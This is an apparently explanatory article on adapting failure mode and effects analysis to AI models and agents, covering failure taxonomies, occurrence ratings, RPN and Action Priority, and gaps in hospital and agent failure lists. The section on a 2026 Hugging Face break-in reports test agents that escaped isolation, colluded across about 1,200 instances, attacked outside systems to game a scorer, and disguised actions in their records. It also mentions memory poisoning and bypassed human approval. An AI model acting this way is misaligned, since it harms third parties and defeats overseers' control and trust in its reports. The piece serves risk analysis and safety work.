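Many models write code, so a mistake by one is some evidence about the others. In this respect capabilities resemble the standard parts in a hardware catalogue. However, a film resistor stays the same part whatever else is on the board, while what a model can do depends on its instructions and tools, so the evidence goes out of date quickly. A model that can't run code might hand over a program with a bug. If its developers let it run code, it might find the bug, or it might delete a folder. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a system whenever its model, prompt, tools or workflow changes.

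Some capabilities also have a specification that defines failure. A program for sorting names either sorts them or doesn't. Good advice about a divorce is much harder to specify, and two competent reviewers might disagree about whether the model had failed.

The hardest condition to meet is that the units together make up the whole system. A kettle's designer has a parts list, but a developer finds out what a trained model can do by testing it, and the tests only cover capabilities that somebody thought of. There is also no agreed way to divide capabilities into units. One analyst might enter "programming" as a single function, while another divides it into twenty. Programming also overlaps with "mathematics" and "planning". If a model writes a spreadsheet formula that gives the wrong total, the mistake could belong under any of the three, and an analyst who enters it under all of them counts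 it three times.

Tracing the failure of one capability at a time is also difficult, because most tasks use several. An agent that books a trip reads web pages, compares prices, fills in forms and writes messages. If it misreads a date on a web page, the first visible sign may be a hotel reservation for the wrong week, and an analyst who saw only the reservation might blame the wrong capability.

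### Counting the combinations

Capabilities can be harmless separately and harmful together. Looking up where someone works is harmless, and so is writing an email in a friendly style, but a model that does both can help a criminal impersonate a colleague. For *n* capabilities, the numbers of pairs and triples are:

*pairs = n(n − 1) ÷ 2*

*triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2) ÷ 6*

Even a list of 50 capabilities gives 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. If a team spent an hour on each, the pairs would take about 31 working weeks and the triples more than nine years. Discovering a 51st capability would add 50 pairs and another 1,225 triples.

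The usual reason for ignoring pairs of hardware failures, that they are rare and independent, doesn't apply to these combinations, because the capabilities in them are working normally. A general-purpose model always has all 50 capabilities available, and users combine them in everyday tasks.

Most of the combinations are surely uninteresting, so a team could examine only a few, but FMEA gives little help in choosing them. Rismani and colleagues point out that when a method divides a system into parts, its users have to imagine how the parts interact. They contrast FMEA with system theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which analysts map who or what controls each part of a system and look for control actions that would be unsafe. STPA analyzes interactions directly, but its users still have to decide which ones to map.

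### The units that published lists use

Several groups have listed the failures of generative models and agents, mostly using units other than capabilities. *Beyond the ML Model*, the study of software that generates images from text, comes closest to the proposal because part of it starts from what each model in a product should do. In the product it considers, one model blocks requests for adult content, a second generates 16 images for each request, and a third blocks adult images before the user sees them. The researchers found 14 failure modes, including slow generation and filters that work well for one social group but poorly for another.

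This arrangement lets an analyst bring misuse back into an ordinary FMEA by listing a safeguard as a component, with "lets a harmful request through" as one of its failure modes. For example, if an image generator produces a sexual image of a real person on request, the generator has done what it was built to do, but the filter has failed. The worksheet then covers misuse only as far as someone has specified what the safeguard should stop.

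The same researchers analyzed six steps for filtering training data and found 22 failure modes. In six, a filter removed too little, in six it removed too much, in six it did not work, and in four it did something unintended. They had not previously realized that a filter for non-English text could remove recently coined English words, or words used mainly by particular social groups, so the finished model would serve artists from those groups badly. Each analysis took the lead researcher only 10 to 12 hours. The researchers call their lists illustrative and not comprehensive. When they applied STPA to the same filtering steps, they found a problem they had missed with FMEA, in which one team sends its filtering requirements to another too late.

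Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, published in April 2025, relies on experts to foresee failures. It reports that Microsoft's security testers worked with staff across the company on an FMEA of existing agents and ones they expected in the future. The failure modes include memory poisoning, where an attacker plants false information that the agent stores and uses later, and ways around the requirement for human approval.

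Fourteen months later, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven more. The company's testers had spent a year of that time attacking agents in use. They report that the attacks confirmed some of their predictions, disproved others, and uncovered failure modes that nobody had anticipated. The weakness they exploited most consistently was that human approval could be bypassed, sometimes through a series of steps that each looked too minor to review but together had a serious result. An analyst who rated each step separately would probably have missed the serious result.

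*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) divides failures by where they arise in an application built on a language model. The taxonomy has five failure modes in the model's reasoning, five in its inputs and context, and five in the surrounding system. They range from invented facts and endless loops to a drop in accuracy after a company switches to a cheaper model. Vinay drew the categories mainly from earlier research, so they are a useful summary of known problems, but the paper gives no counts that could put a limit on the failures it leaves out.

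Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) used a method closer to the way hardware catalogues are made. For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, they collected 13,602 problem reports and fixes from 40 open-source agent projects and examined a sample of 385 by hand. They sorted the faults into 34 types in 14 categories. The largest category, with 72 faults, was problems with the other software packages an agent depends on. Most of the list would be familiar to any programmer, and its units are parts of the software around the model.

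Shah and colleagues then surveyed 145 developers, and 122 said the taxonomy broadly reflected their experience. Others described gaps, such as output that looks valid but is logically wrong, and agents that keep running up costs after finishing a task. The survey is a good way to check the taxonomy against failures that developers already know about, but it can't reveal failures that none of them has met. Shah and colleagues say that the developers' approval "does not establish completeness".

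### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 is a test case for such lists. During OpenAI's internal tests of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, some agents got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and says they were operating under reduced safeguards.

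METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, even though they noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

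Many of these agents had tasks that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible, and the agents looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, an earlier news report, says they were trying to steal solutions. The difference would matter on an FMEA worksheet, because the obvious action if the agents wanted the answers is to guard the answers better, but if the cause was an impossible task, the developers can also check that every task has a solution.

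The table compares four parts of the incident with the taxonomies of Vinay and of Shah and colleagues, to check whether a list published before July 2026 would have prepared a team for it. A category fits a part of the incident if it would have given an engineer a reason to test for that part.

| Part of the incident | Nearest category in Vinay | Nearest category in Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
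| Agents try to trick the scorer | Failure to follow task constraints: fits | Agent lifecycle and state: poor fit, covers skipped tasks and endless loops |
| Isolated agents communicate | Communication breakdowns between agents: the opposite problem | System coordination: poor fit, covers badly synchronized work |
| Agents enter another company's systems | Misalignment with business rules: loose fit | External access: the opposite problem, covers agents that can't connect |
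| Some agents falsify the record of their own actions | None | Execution monitoring: partial fit, covers missing or wrong logs |

The only category in Vinay's taxonomy that clearly fits, "failure to follow task constraints", is very broad. It includes an answer with sound reasoning in the wrong format, so a tester could work through the category without considering a break-in. Two other failures in the taxonomy are the reverse of what happened: agents losing contact with each other, and agents being unable to reach an outside service. In OpenAI's tests, those would have been the correct results.

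Neither taxonomy was designed for this purpose. Shah and colleagues studied faults that developers had reported and fixed, and people don't usually report a bug when an agent succeeds at something nobody asked for. Both taxonomies mainly cover ways of doing less than was required, whereas the incident belongs under "exceeds its authorization".

The seven failure modes that Microsoft added in June 2026 are closer in subject because they concern security. However, six of them start with an attacker or with something an attacker has already compromised. In "goal hijacking", for example, hostile instructions redirect an agent, but METR's account includes no outsider who redirected OpenAI's agents. Engineers who tested only for those six would not have tested for the actual danger, which was that the agents would attack someone else.

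### What a better row could have changed

The three headings would have given an analyst a place for the incident, and the invented row "gets around a restriction to finish the task" describes it fairly well. But such a row is easy to write afterwards, and OpenAI had clearly considered the possibility in general terms, since it had controls to isolate the agents. Listing a failure mode also protects no one unless someone responds when the failure is detected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments, and failed to act on them.

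Detection was also weaker in these tests than in OpenAI's public products. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the safeguards it uses in production would have identified the incident as unsafe. An analyst should therefore give the same failure mode different detection scores in testing and in public use. The agents' records were also not fully reliable. METR found that the agents had disguised actions in about 7% of the records it examined. The disguises it found were all small trials, but it couldn't rule out having missed better disguises.

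Severity would have been harder to get right. An analyst traces one failure at a time, so they would naturally write a row about one agent escaping its limits. METR concludes that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples are combinations of capabilities within one model, so they leave out what many copies might do together.

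Copies of a model are also prone to common-cause failure, like relays from one faulty batch. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the main message board when the attack started quickly joined in. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and warn against multiplying their separate reliabilities.

Their own table of AI failures, from September 2026, includes such an event among its 12 failure modes, each listed with causes, signs and controls. They call it "evaluation-containment failure". Its causes include reduced safeguards and unintended routes out of the test environment, its signs include traffic that crosses the test boundary, and its controls include lists of approved destinations and automatic isolation. An engineer could act on all of these. But Pan and colleagues cite the 2026 incidents in the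 same paper, so the row records what developers have learned and isn't evidence that an FMEA would have predicted the failure.

Other rows are harder to use because some name causes and others name failures. For example, "distribution drift" is a change in the inputs, and it can cause "hallucination", an unsupported answer, which has its own row. Pan and colleagues assign each row to one or more of four levels, from technical parts up to networks of agents and their oversight. This helps, but several rows span two or three levels, so it is still hard to see what is missing from the list.

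### Using a list that is incomplete

For testing, a developer could reasonably argue that a complete list is unnecessary, because a team has limited time and even a partial list gives it somewhere to start. Microsoft presents its taxonomy this way. It tells developers to ask whether each category can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it. For "exceeds its authorization", a team could test whether agents stay within their limits when a task is impossible, without first listing everything else the model can do.

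An incomplete list can also help people decide which warnings to read. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) used severity categories adapted from FMEA to sort the output of monitors on an early-stage agent system for auditing accounts. In 220 runs on invented documents, some with deliberate errors, the monitors produced more than 10,000 findings. Fixed rules sent 97% of the findings to automatic tracking and about 2%, or 243, to people.

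The same experiment shows the risk in relying on such a list. The monitors could not distinguish documents with deliberate errors from clean ones, because defects in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference. A reader of all 243 findings would have learned about those defects but nothing about the planted errors. Boston and colleagues reasonably conclude that a team should fix the defects first. Until it does, the lack of a warning about an error is very weak evidence that the error is absent.

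Lists of agent failure modes could also improve if companies recorded more incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, and has itself documented dozens more across the major AI companies. Pooled records could start a failure-mode library for agents. A report that an agent "broke out of its test environment" gives about as little detail as a repair technician's note that a relay "failed", so the records would be most useful if each entry stated the model, its tools, its permissions and its safeguards.

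## Rating occurrence and criticality without failure-rate data

A team that has listed its failure modes has to decide which to deal with first. For hardware, engineers can combine the severity of each failure mode with its expected frequency, which they estimate from failure rates. Nobody has such rates for neural networks, so analysts use substitutes such as test results or expert opinion. These can be useful, but each depends on an assumption that may not hold once people start using the model.

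### The criticality number

In an FMECA, the analyst can calculate a criticality number for each failure mode:

*C = β × α × λ × t*

- *β* is the probability that the failure mode leads to the effect on the worksheet.
- *α* is the share of the part's failures that take this form, usually from a failure-mode library.
- *λ* is the part's overall failure rate.
- *t* is the time in operation.

Take a relay that fails 0.1 times per million hours, the same rate as the kettle's relay. Suppose that in 30% of its failures the contacts weld shut, and that half of these cause a fire. Over 10,000 hours of use:

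*C = 0.5 × 0.3 × (0.1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 10,000 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴*

The analyst should therefore expect about one such fire for every 6,700 relays. Because *C* is an expected number of failures, doubling it means twice as many expected failures, and the analyst can add the *C* values of all failure modes of the same severity.

### What each term would need for a network

The failure rate and the operating time are the hardest terms to carry over. A relay's chance of having failed grows with its hours of use, but a finished network doesn't wear out. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on software that contains machine-learned models, draws the contrast with a steel axle on a train. Whether one axle breaks is largely independent of the others, so engineers can treat breakages as random. Most trained models make the same mistake every time they get the same input, and so does every copy of the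 model. (A chatbot that picks its words partly at random may fail on a prompt only sometimes, but its chance of failing still depends on the prompt.)

How often a network fails therefore depends on the inputs it receives, as in the earlier example of a model that misreads more runway images at night than during the day. An analyst could adapt the formula by replacing *λ × t* with *p × n*, where *n* is the number of inputs and *p* is the share on which the network fails.

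The other two terms also need data from the conditions of use. The analyst finds *α* by collecting the network's errors and sorting them into failure modes. The value of *β* depends, for example, on how often a missed pedestrian is in the car's path and how often the car detects that person in a later image.

Converting between error rates per input and failure rates per hour is difficult too. Aviation engineers may have to show that a catastrophic event has a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, whereas machine-learning engineers usually measure errors per input. A network that processes ten camera images a second processes 36,000 an hour. If any single error could cause a catastrophe and errors were independent, the network could make at most one error in 36 trillion images. But errors in successive images of the same runway are not independent, so this calculation isn't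 valid. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) warns that the two fields often define key concepts differently, even though both use probability.

### Test error rates

An FMEA rates each failure mode separately. Ranjith reads 94% accuracy as a failure rate of about 6%, which is correct only for all the errors on the test set together.

Suppose a team tests a lesion-detection program on 1,000 scans, half of which contain a lesion. The program misses 50 lesions and reports 10 that aren't there, so it is 94% accurate. The occurrence is 5% for missed lesions and 1% for false alarms. An analyst who entered the overall error rate of 6% for both failure modes would count every error twice.

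Even the separate figures apply only to that mix of scans. If 1 in 100 of a clinic's patients has a lesion, the same program gives very different results:

| Per 1,000 scans | Test set | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Missed lesions | 50 | 1 |
| False alarms | 10 | About 20 |
| Accuracy | 94% | About 98% |

Missed lesions have become 50 times rarer and false alarms twice as common, although the program hasn't changed. The analyst also has to say whether the rate is a share of scans or of lesions, because in the clinic the program misses a lesion in only 0.1% of scans but still misses 10% of the lesions.

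*Planning for Mistakes* gives a more extreme example of a train's obstacle detector that is 99.99% accurate on average but never recognizes wheelchair users. The failure is rare across all images because few of them show wheelchair users. The chapter concludes that designers should treat mistakes as inevitable and not expect to predict even how often they will happen. This is good advice for designing safeguards, but it doesn't help a team decide which of 200 failure modes to address first.

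### When a test finds no failures

Car makers accept that testing can justify a lower occurrence rating. A note in the *FMEA Handbook* originally allowed this only for ratings of 7 to 10, but a correction extended it to any rating (AIAG, 2020). How low can a rating go when the tests find nothing wrong?

If a network fails on a share *p* of inputs, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without failing is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would make this chance 5%:

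*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. For a model that people use a million times a day, that would be 1,000 failures a day.

The bound can be compared with the occurrence scale in *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (2021), which defines its ratings by frequency:

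| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures a day at a million uses | Rating at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 7–8 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 5–6 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 2–4 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |

A team that has run 3,000 trials can't justify an occurrence rating below 5 from those trials alone, even for a failure it has never seen. Justifying the lowest rating would take three million trials.

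Other scales count failures over time, so the rating depends on how often the system is used. Kornek and Bert (2024) give their hospital department's scale in *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy*, where 10 means "many times a day", 6 means once a week, 3 means several times a year and 1 means virtually never. If a clinic treats 2,500 patients a year, a failure rate of 0.1% gives two or three failures a year and a rating of 3. The same rate in a model with a million uses a day would score 10. A worksheet for a widely used model should therefore state the expected number of uses next to the occurrence rating.

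The bound also requires independent trials. If a team writes 30 prompts and makes 100 small variations of each, it has 3,000 prompts but may have tested only 30 distinct situations. Someone also has to recognize failures when they happen, since a test with no recorded failures may have had some that nobody noticed.

### Expert scores

A team without useful failure counts usually asks experts. In Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, seven staff at a UK cancer center separately scored 34 possible failures in lung radiotherapy. For 17 of the failures, their scores for severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than 5 points, and for 10 the gap was 7 or more.

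Much of the disagreement arose because one row can cover very different events, so one person may imagine a severe but rare error while another imagines a mild but common one. For example, when the team rated the risk of a doctor outlining the tumor incorrectly, they considered a gross error and gave it a risk priority number (RPN) of 120. When Gilmore and Rowbottom later considered a subtle error, which is less severe but more common and harder to notice, the RPN doubled to 240.

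The staff agreed on final scores at a meeting, but their agreement doesn't show that the scores were right. Incident reports from the previous two years suggested that the team had overestimated how often failures happen. However, reporting was voluntary, and staff can't report errors they don't notice, so the scores were hard to check even for a service that had treated 750 patients in that time.

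Experts have less experience to draw on when they rate a network's failure modes than when they rate human errors. A physicist may know from years of work how colleagues misjudge an outline, but may never have seen software label a spine as a bladder.

Clearer definitions can reduce disagreement, which is one reason Schmitt and colleagues wrote new rating criteria for their ML FMEA in 2026. But their method rates steps in developing a model, and the frequency of a mistake in development isn't the frequency of the resulting failure. If a team mislabels one type of vehicle once, the model may repeat the mistake thousands of times a day. An analyst can use a step's rating to prioritize improvements to the pipeline, but needs other evidence to estimate how often the model will fail.

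### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A test without failures may still contain near misses, such as harmful requests that the model refused but had a small chance of complying with. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses to estimate how a language model will behave on far more prompts than anyone has tested. They first measure the probability *p* that each test prompt produces a harmful response, either by running the prompt many times or by calculating the probability of particular words.

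They then convert each probability into a score, *ψ = −log(−log p)*, which rises as *p* rises. If *S(ψ)* is the share of prompts that score above *ψ*, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, gives reasons to expect roughly a straight line among the highest scores:

*log S(ψ) = aψ + b*

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer prompts. On such a line, −log *p* for the riskiest prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this invented example, it halves each time:

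| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest one produces a harmful response |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

The analyst could enter in the worksheet that about 1 prompt in 100,000 has at least a 10% chance of producing a harmful response, although no prompt in the test had a chance close to 10%. The analyst should also consider the total risk from prompts that are individually safer. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%.

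Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts about dangerous chemicals and biological agents to forecast the riskiest of up to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. When they forecast how common dangerous prompts were, the typical error was a factor of six or seven. These forecasts are accurate enough for an occurrence scale with tenfold steps, and much better than assuming that a failure that didn't appear in the test will never happen.

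The forecast can be far too low when the test leaves out the riskiest kind of prompt. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out that the forecast assumes that the highest scores continue along the line and that the test includes the kinds of input that will be riskiest in use. They tested eleven language models on real prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven, and by a factor of about 60 in one set of prompts chosen to illustrate a large error.

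A better formula might not help. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's behavior on common inputs reveals little about its behavior on rare ones, nobody can use the common cases to forecast the rare ones. They propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. In a game where a small language model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60.

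A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one version of the training, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The researchers' main method therefore blocks changes that would make the forecast more accurate by raising the risk. They have tested it only on models with up to 8 billion weights, and on new tasks of the same kinds used in training.

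### How the estimates break

All these estimates come from particular inputs and a particular version of the model, and from people who were mostly not trying to make it fail:

| Estimate | Main assumption | If the inputs shift | If someone attacks | If the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error rate | The test has the same mix of inputs as real use | Some failure modes become more common and others rarer | The attacker can send only inputs that fail | The rate describes the old version |
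| Bound from a test with no failures | Trials are independent and drawn from real use | New kinds of input were never sampled | One failing input is enough, however rare | The count starts again from zero |
| Expert score | The experts have seen enough similar cases | Their experience is of other conditions | They may have rated only ordinary use | Their experience is of the old version |
| Criteria for pipeline steps | Mistakes in a step reflect errors in the model | A step done well for one setting may not suit another | Ratings for accidents may not cover sabotage | The team must rate the changed steps again |
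| Forecast from near misses | The line continues and the test includes the riskiest kinds of input | The new inputs may follow a different line | Attackers adapt their prompts | The new version needs a new line |

Even a small shift in the inputs can matter. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their most extreme risks, if the number of uses is large enough. A model's failure rate can also more than double without triggering an alert, as in one of Ranjith's examples, where accuracy falls from 94% to 87% over six months.

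Failures caused by an attacker are harder to allow for because the attacker partly decides how often they occur. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of someone putting a sticker on a station platform, which an autonomous train always mistakes for an obstacle. An analyst can't use the train's past error rate to predict how often that will happen. Analysts should probably give deliberate attacks their own rows and rate how much effort each would take.

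### What goes wrong when analysts multiply the ratings

Multiplying the three ratings into an RPN is quick, but it can rank a severe failure mode below a milder one. In Gilmore and Rowbottom's analysis, treating the wrong patient scored 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection, which gives an RPN of 40. Failing to take a requested image scored 4 for all three, which gives 64. Treating the wrong patient ranked 31st of the 36 failure modes on the original list.

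The main fault of the risk priority number (RPN) is that it multiplies ratings as if they were quantities, when they only give a rank order. On Kornek and Bert's detection scale, a rating of 5 means 2% of failures go undetected, and a rating of 10 means at least 50% do. Going from 5 to 10 doubles the RPN, but the share of undetected failures rises at least 25-fold.

The same scale can be used to convert the two sets of ratings back into frequencies. A failure rated 10, 2, 2 happens once a year and goes undetected 0.2% of the time, so it would cause a premature death about once in 500 years. A failure rated 4, 4, 4 happens once a month and goes undetected 1% of the time, so it would cause mild side effects about once in eight years. People could reasonably disagree about which is worse, but the second has an RPN 1.6 times as high, so it is treated as more important even though nobody decided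 that it should be.

Very different failures can also get the same RPN. A failure rated 2, 2, 10, which causes inconvenience once a year and almost always goes undetected, scores 40 as well. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different RPNs. Multiplying the ratings also compounds disagreement between experts, and Kornek and Bert cite a study in which this disagreement could change an RPN by a factor of up to 12.

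Finally, halving either the occurrence rating or the detection rating halves the RPN, so a team can make a dangerous failure mode look acceptable by adding a check instead of preventing the failure. This would be reasonable if the team had measured how well the check works, but it often has to guess. Mercolli and colleagues use RPNs in their own example, but ask whether it is meaningful to multiply the severity, occurrence and detection ratings at all.

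### Action Priority

The 2019 *FMEA Handbook* replaced the RPN in automotive work with Action Priority, a table that rates each combination of severity, occurrence and detection ratings as high, medium or low priority. A team must act on a high priority, should act on a medium one and can act on a low one. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. According to Kornek and Bert, it assigns 318 of the 1,000 combinations to high, 214 to medium and 468 to low.

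The table assumes the handbook's own rating scales, so a hospital with different scales would have to review all 1,000 entries. Kornek and Bert avoid this by using a weighted sum of severity *S*, occurrence *O* and detection *D*:

*y = 1.34S + 1.20O + 0.46D*

They chose these weights because, in simulations, the weights led to about as many corrective actions as the automotive table. A sum of at least 15.5 is medium, at least 19.2 is high, and at least 24 is very high. They added the very high level for actions that can't wait. Any failure mode with a severity or occurrence rating of 1 is low. For their own department, they lowered the three limits to 14, 18 and 23.

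Ratings of 10, 2 and 2 give 16.7, and ratings of 4, 4 and 4 give 12.0, so the failure mode that could kill someone now ranks first. 16.7 is medium and 12.0 is low under either set of limits.

Action Priority also required fewer corrective actions in the simulations, with an average of 1.7 per failure mode using the automotive table, compared with 3.6 using RPNs. But the RPN limits were stricter and left about 47% less risk, measured as severity times occurrence. Kornek and Bert acknowledge that the limits are arbitrary in both methods, so the lower number of actions doesn't show that Action Priority is more efficient.

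The low weight on detection is a drawback for networks, because a team that buys a finished network often can't prevent the network's errors and may rely mainly on a person or a monitor to catch them. The low weight suits a factory, where preventing a defect is usually better than finding it later.

### A worked medical example

Mercolli and colleagues' illustrative row for a non-robust model, rated 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detection, shows how much depends on the occurrence rating. They chose the 3 on the assumption that nobody deliberately alters the scans. This table shows what happens if the analyst keeps the other two ratings and changes only that one:

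| Occurrence | RPN | Weighted sum | Level with the general limits | Level with the department's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160 | 17.7 | Medium | Medium |
| 3 | 240 | 18.9 | Medium | High |
| 4 | 320 | 20.1 | High | High |
| 10 | 800 | 27.3 | Very high | Very high |

(The two papers define their ratings differently, so this only illustrates the arithmetic.)

Raising or lowering the occurrence rating by one point changes the RPN by 80 and can change the action level. The last row shows a mistake an analyst could realistically make. On the scale Mercolli and colleagues use, any failure rate above 5% scores 10, so an analyst who followed Ranjith and read 94% accuracy as a 6% failure rate would enter 10. The same network could therefore be a medium or a very high priority, depending on which weak estimate the analyst preferred.

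### Ranking by severity alone

If the occurrence rating is little more than a guess, a team could rank failure modes by severity alone. An analyst can work out what happens when a network misses a tumor without knowing how often it will miss one. The severity rating also stays valid through many changes that would invalidate an occurrence rating, such as retraining the model on new data. It would have to change only if people used the model differently, for example if doctors stopped reviewing its results.

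Ranking by severity also prevents an optimistic guess from moving a fatal failure down the list. Gilmore and Rowbottom make a similar argument about treating the wrong patient. This error is rare and staff can usually catch it, so it gets a low RPN, and a team that relied on RPNs might never look at it again.

However, severity alone can't rank the failure modes at the top of the list. A general-purpose model might have dozens that could end in someone's death, such as a wrong drug dose or a faulty brake repair, and a team can't work on all of them first. Ranking by severity alone also puts failures that do little harm each time but happen constantly too low on the list. If a model were used a million times a day, a mild error in 0.1% of answers would affect about 1,000 people daily.

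Gilmore and Rowbottom's method deals with the first of these problems. They subtract 1 from each rating and write the results as a three-digit code in the order severity, occurrence, detection. Treating the wrong patient becomes 911 and a missed image becomes 333. When the failure modes are sorted by this code, treating the wrong patient rises from 31st to joint third.

For a network, the code also helps by putting the two least reliable ratings last. These ratings only affect the order of failure modes with the same severity, so errors in them can't move a failure that might kill someone below one that only causes a delay. Frequent mild failures would still need a separate list, ranked by the number of people they affect.

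## Testing a finished list for missing failure modes

Ratings can only rank the failure modes a team has already listed. To find out how many are missing, the team has to compare its list with something else, such as a second team's list or a record of real failures. Most published comparisons come from hospitals, where staff know the process well. Analysts will probably miss at least as much on a neural network.

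### Two hospital teams and one process

In 2009, two teams at hospitals in the same English National Health Service trust separately carried out an FMEA on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that need careful monitoring. The teams divided the process into similar steps and each listed 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists. Their RPNs also differed markedly, so they would have dealt with different failures first.

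Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked these lists against what happened on the wards. A researcher followed staff for two weeks and found the same main steps as the teams, so the list of components was sound, but the failure modes were less complete. Of the 22 comparable incidents that staff had reported with the two drugs over the previous three years, nine were of types that neither team had listed. Seven of the nine were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the records.

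Gilmore and Rowbottom compared their lung radiotherapy FMEA with two years of incident reports. They also cite a similar comparison by Yang and colleagues for stereotactic body radiotherapy, which delivers a few large, precisely aimed doses. The results are close to each other:

| Process | Incidents compared | Not on the FMEA list |
|---|---|---|
| Two antibiotics | 22 | 9 (41%) |
| Lung radiotherapy | 38 | 13 (34%) |
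| Stereotactic body radiotherapy | 33 | 13 (39%) |

In the first two processes, most of the missing failures were things that staff did late or not at all. Of the 13 that Gilmore and Rowbottom's team missed, six were delays, three were problems with appointment times and two were images that nobody took. They explain that the team had mainly discussed wrong actions, and that delays are easy to overlook because they often cause no measurable physical harm.

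Better prompts could have caught some of these. The military standard's checklist already includes the question of whether each output could fail to start when required. A team that applied this question to "give the antibiotic" would have listed omitted doses.

Gilmore and Rowbottom add that the failures they missed had low severity scores. This is only mildly reassuring. None of the 38 reports recorded any harm to a patient, so we can't tell from the log whether the list also leaves out severe failures.

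### How much lists for similar processes differ

Many FMEAs have covered radiosurgery, which aims a high dose of radiation at a small target. Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, show that these analyses list between 99 and 409 failure modes. The lists differed in length even within one study, in which three Brazilian centers each analyzed radiosurgery and two of them listed 104 and 135 failure modes.

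The lists differ in length partly because some teams spent more time on them. According to Gilmore and Rowbottom, the list of 409 took about 258 hours of staff time, while their own list of 36 took about 30. Clinics also have different equipment, and some teams split the same failures into more entries. A longer list is therefore not necessarily more complete.

Hindmarsh and colleagues pooled the failure modes that each study had rated as high-risk. They collected 579 entries for the patient's path through treatment and matched similar ones, which left about 317 different failure modes. Six came up about 15 times or more, including errors in the prescribed dose (25 times) and in contouring (21). But the studies overlapped so little that the reviewers gave up their original aim of comparing results. The overlap was small partly because the studies used different thresholds for "high-risk",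 so it doesn't prove that each clinic overlooked what the others found.

Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) review the weaknesses of FMEA in engineering generally in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*. They report that teams often find failure modes by brainstorming, and tend to miss unexpected interactions between components and risks where the work of different disciplines meets. These weaknesses also apply to products that contain a neural network.

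### What language models added to an expert list

A team of physicists, software developers and quality engineers used four language models to look for gaps in the two earlier FMEAs of the Radiation Planning Assistant (*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, 2026).

The models suggested 190 failure modes. The team rejected 44 as vague, implausible or irrelevant, removed 67 duplicates, and judged the remaining 79 to be valid and new. When the experts scored these, most were minor and the average RPN was 36. Only three scored above 125, the threshold for high risk, and all three concerned responsibility for checking the software's work. In the highest-ranked one, users skip a check because they assume that the software or a colleague has already done it. Two groups of users in South Africa found this plausible, although they said their own procedures made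 it less likely.

How new these failure modes are depends on what counts as a separate failure mode. The larger of the two earlier lists already included "necessary physics QA [quality assurance] not performed", which is much the same as skipping a check. The team counted the new entry separately because its cause was confusion about roles, not excessive trust in automation. But a failure mode is supposed to be distinct from its cause, so a stricter analyst would have added the new cause to the existing row.

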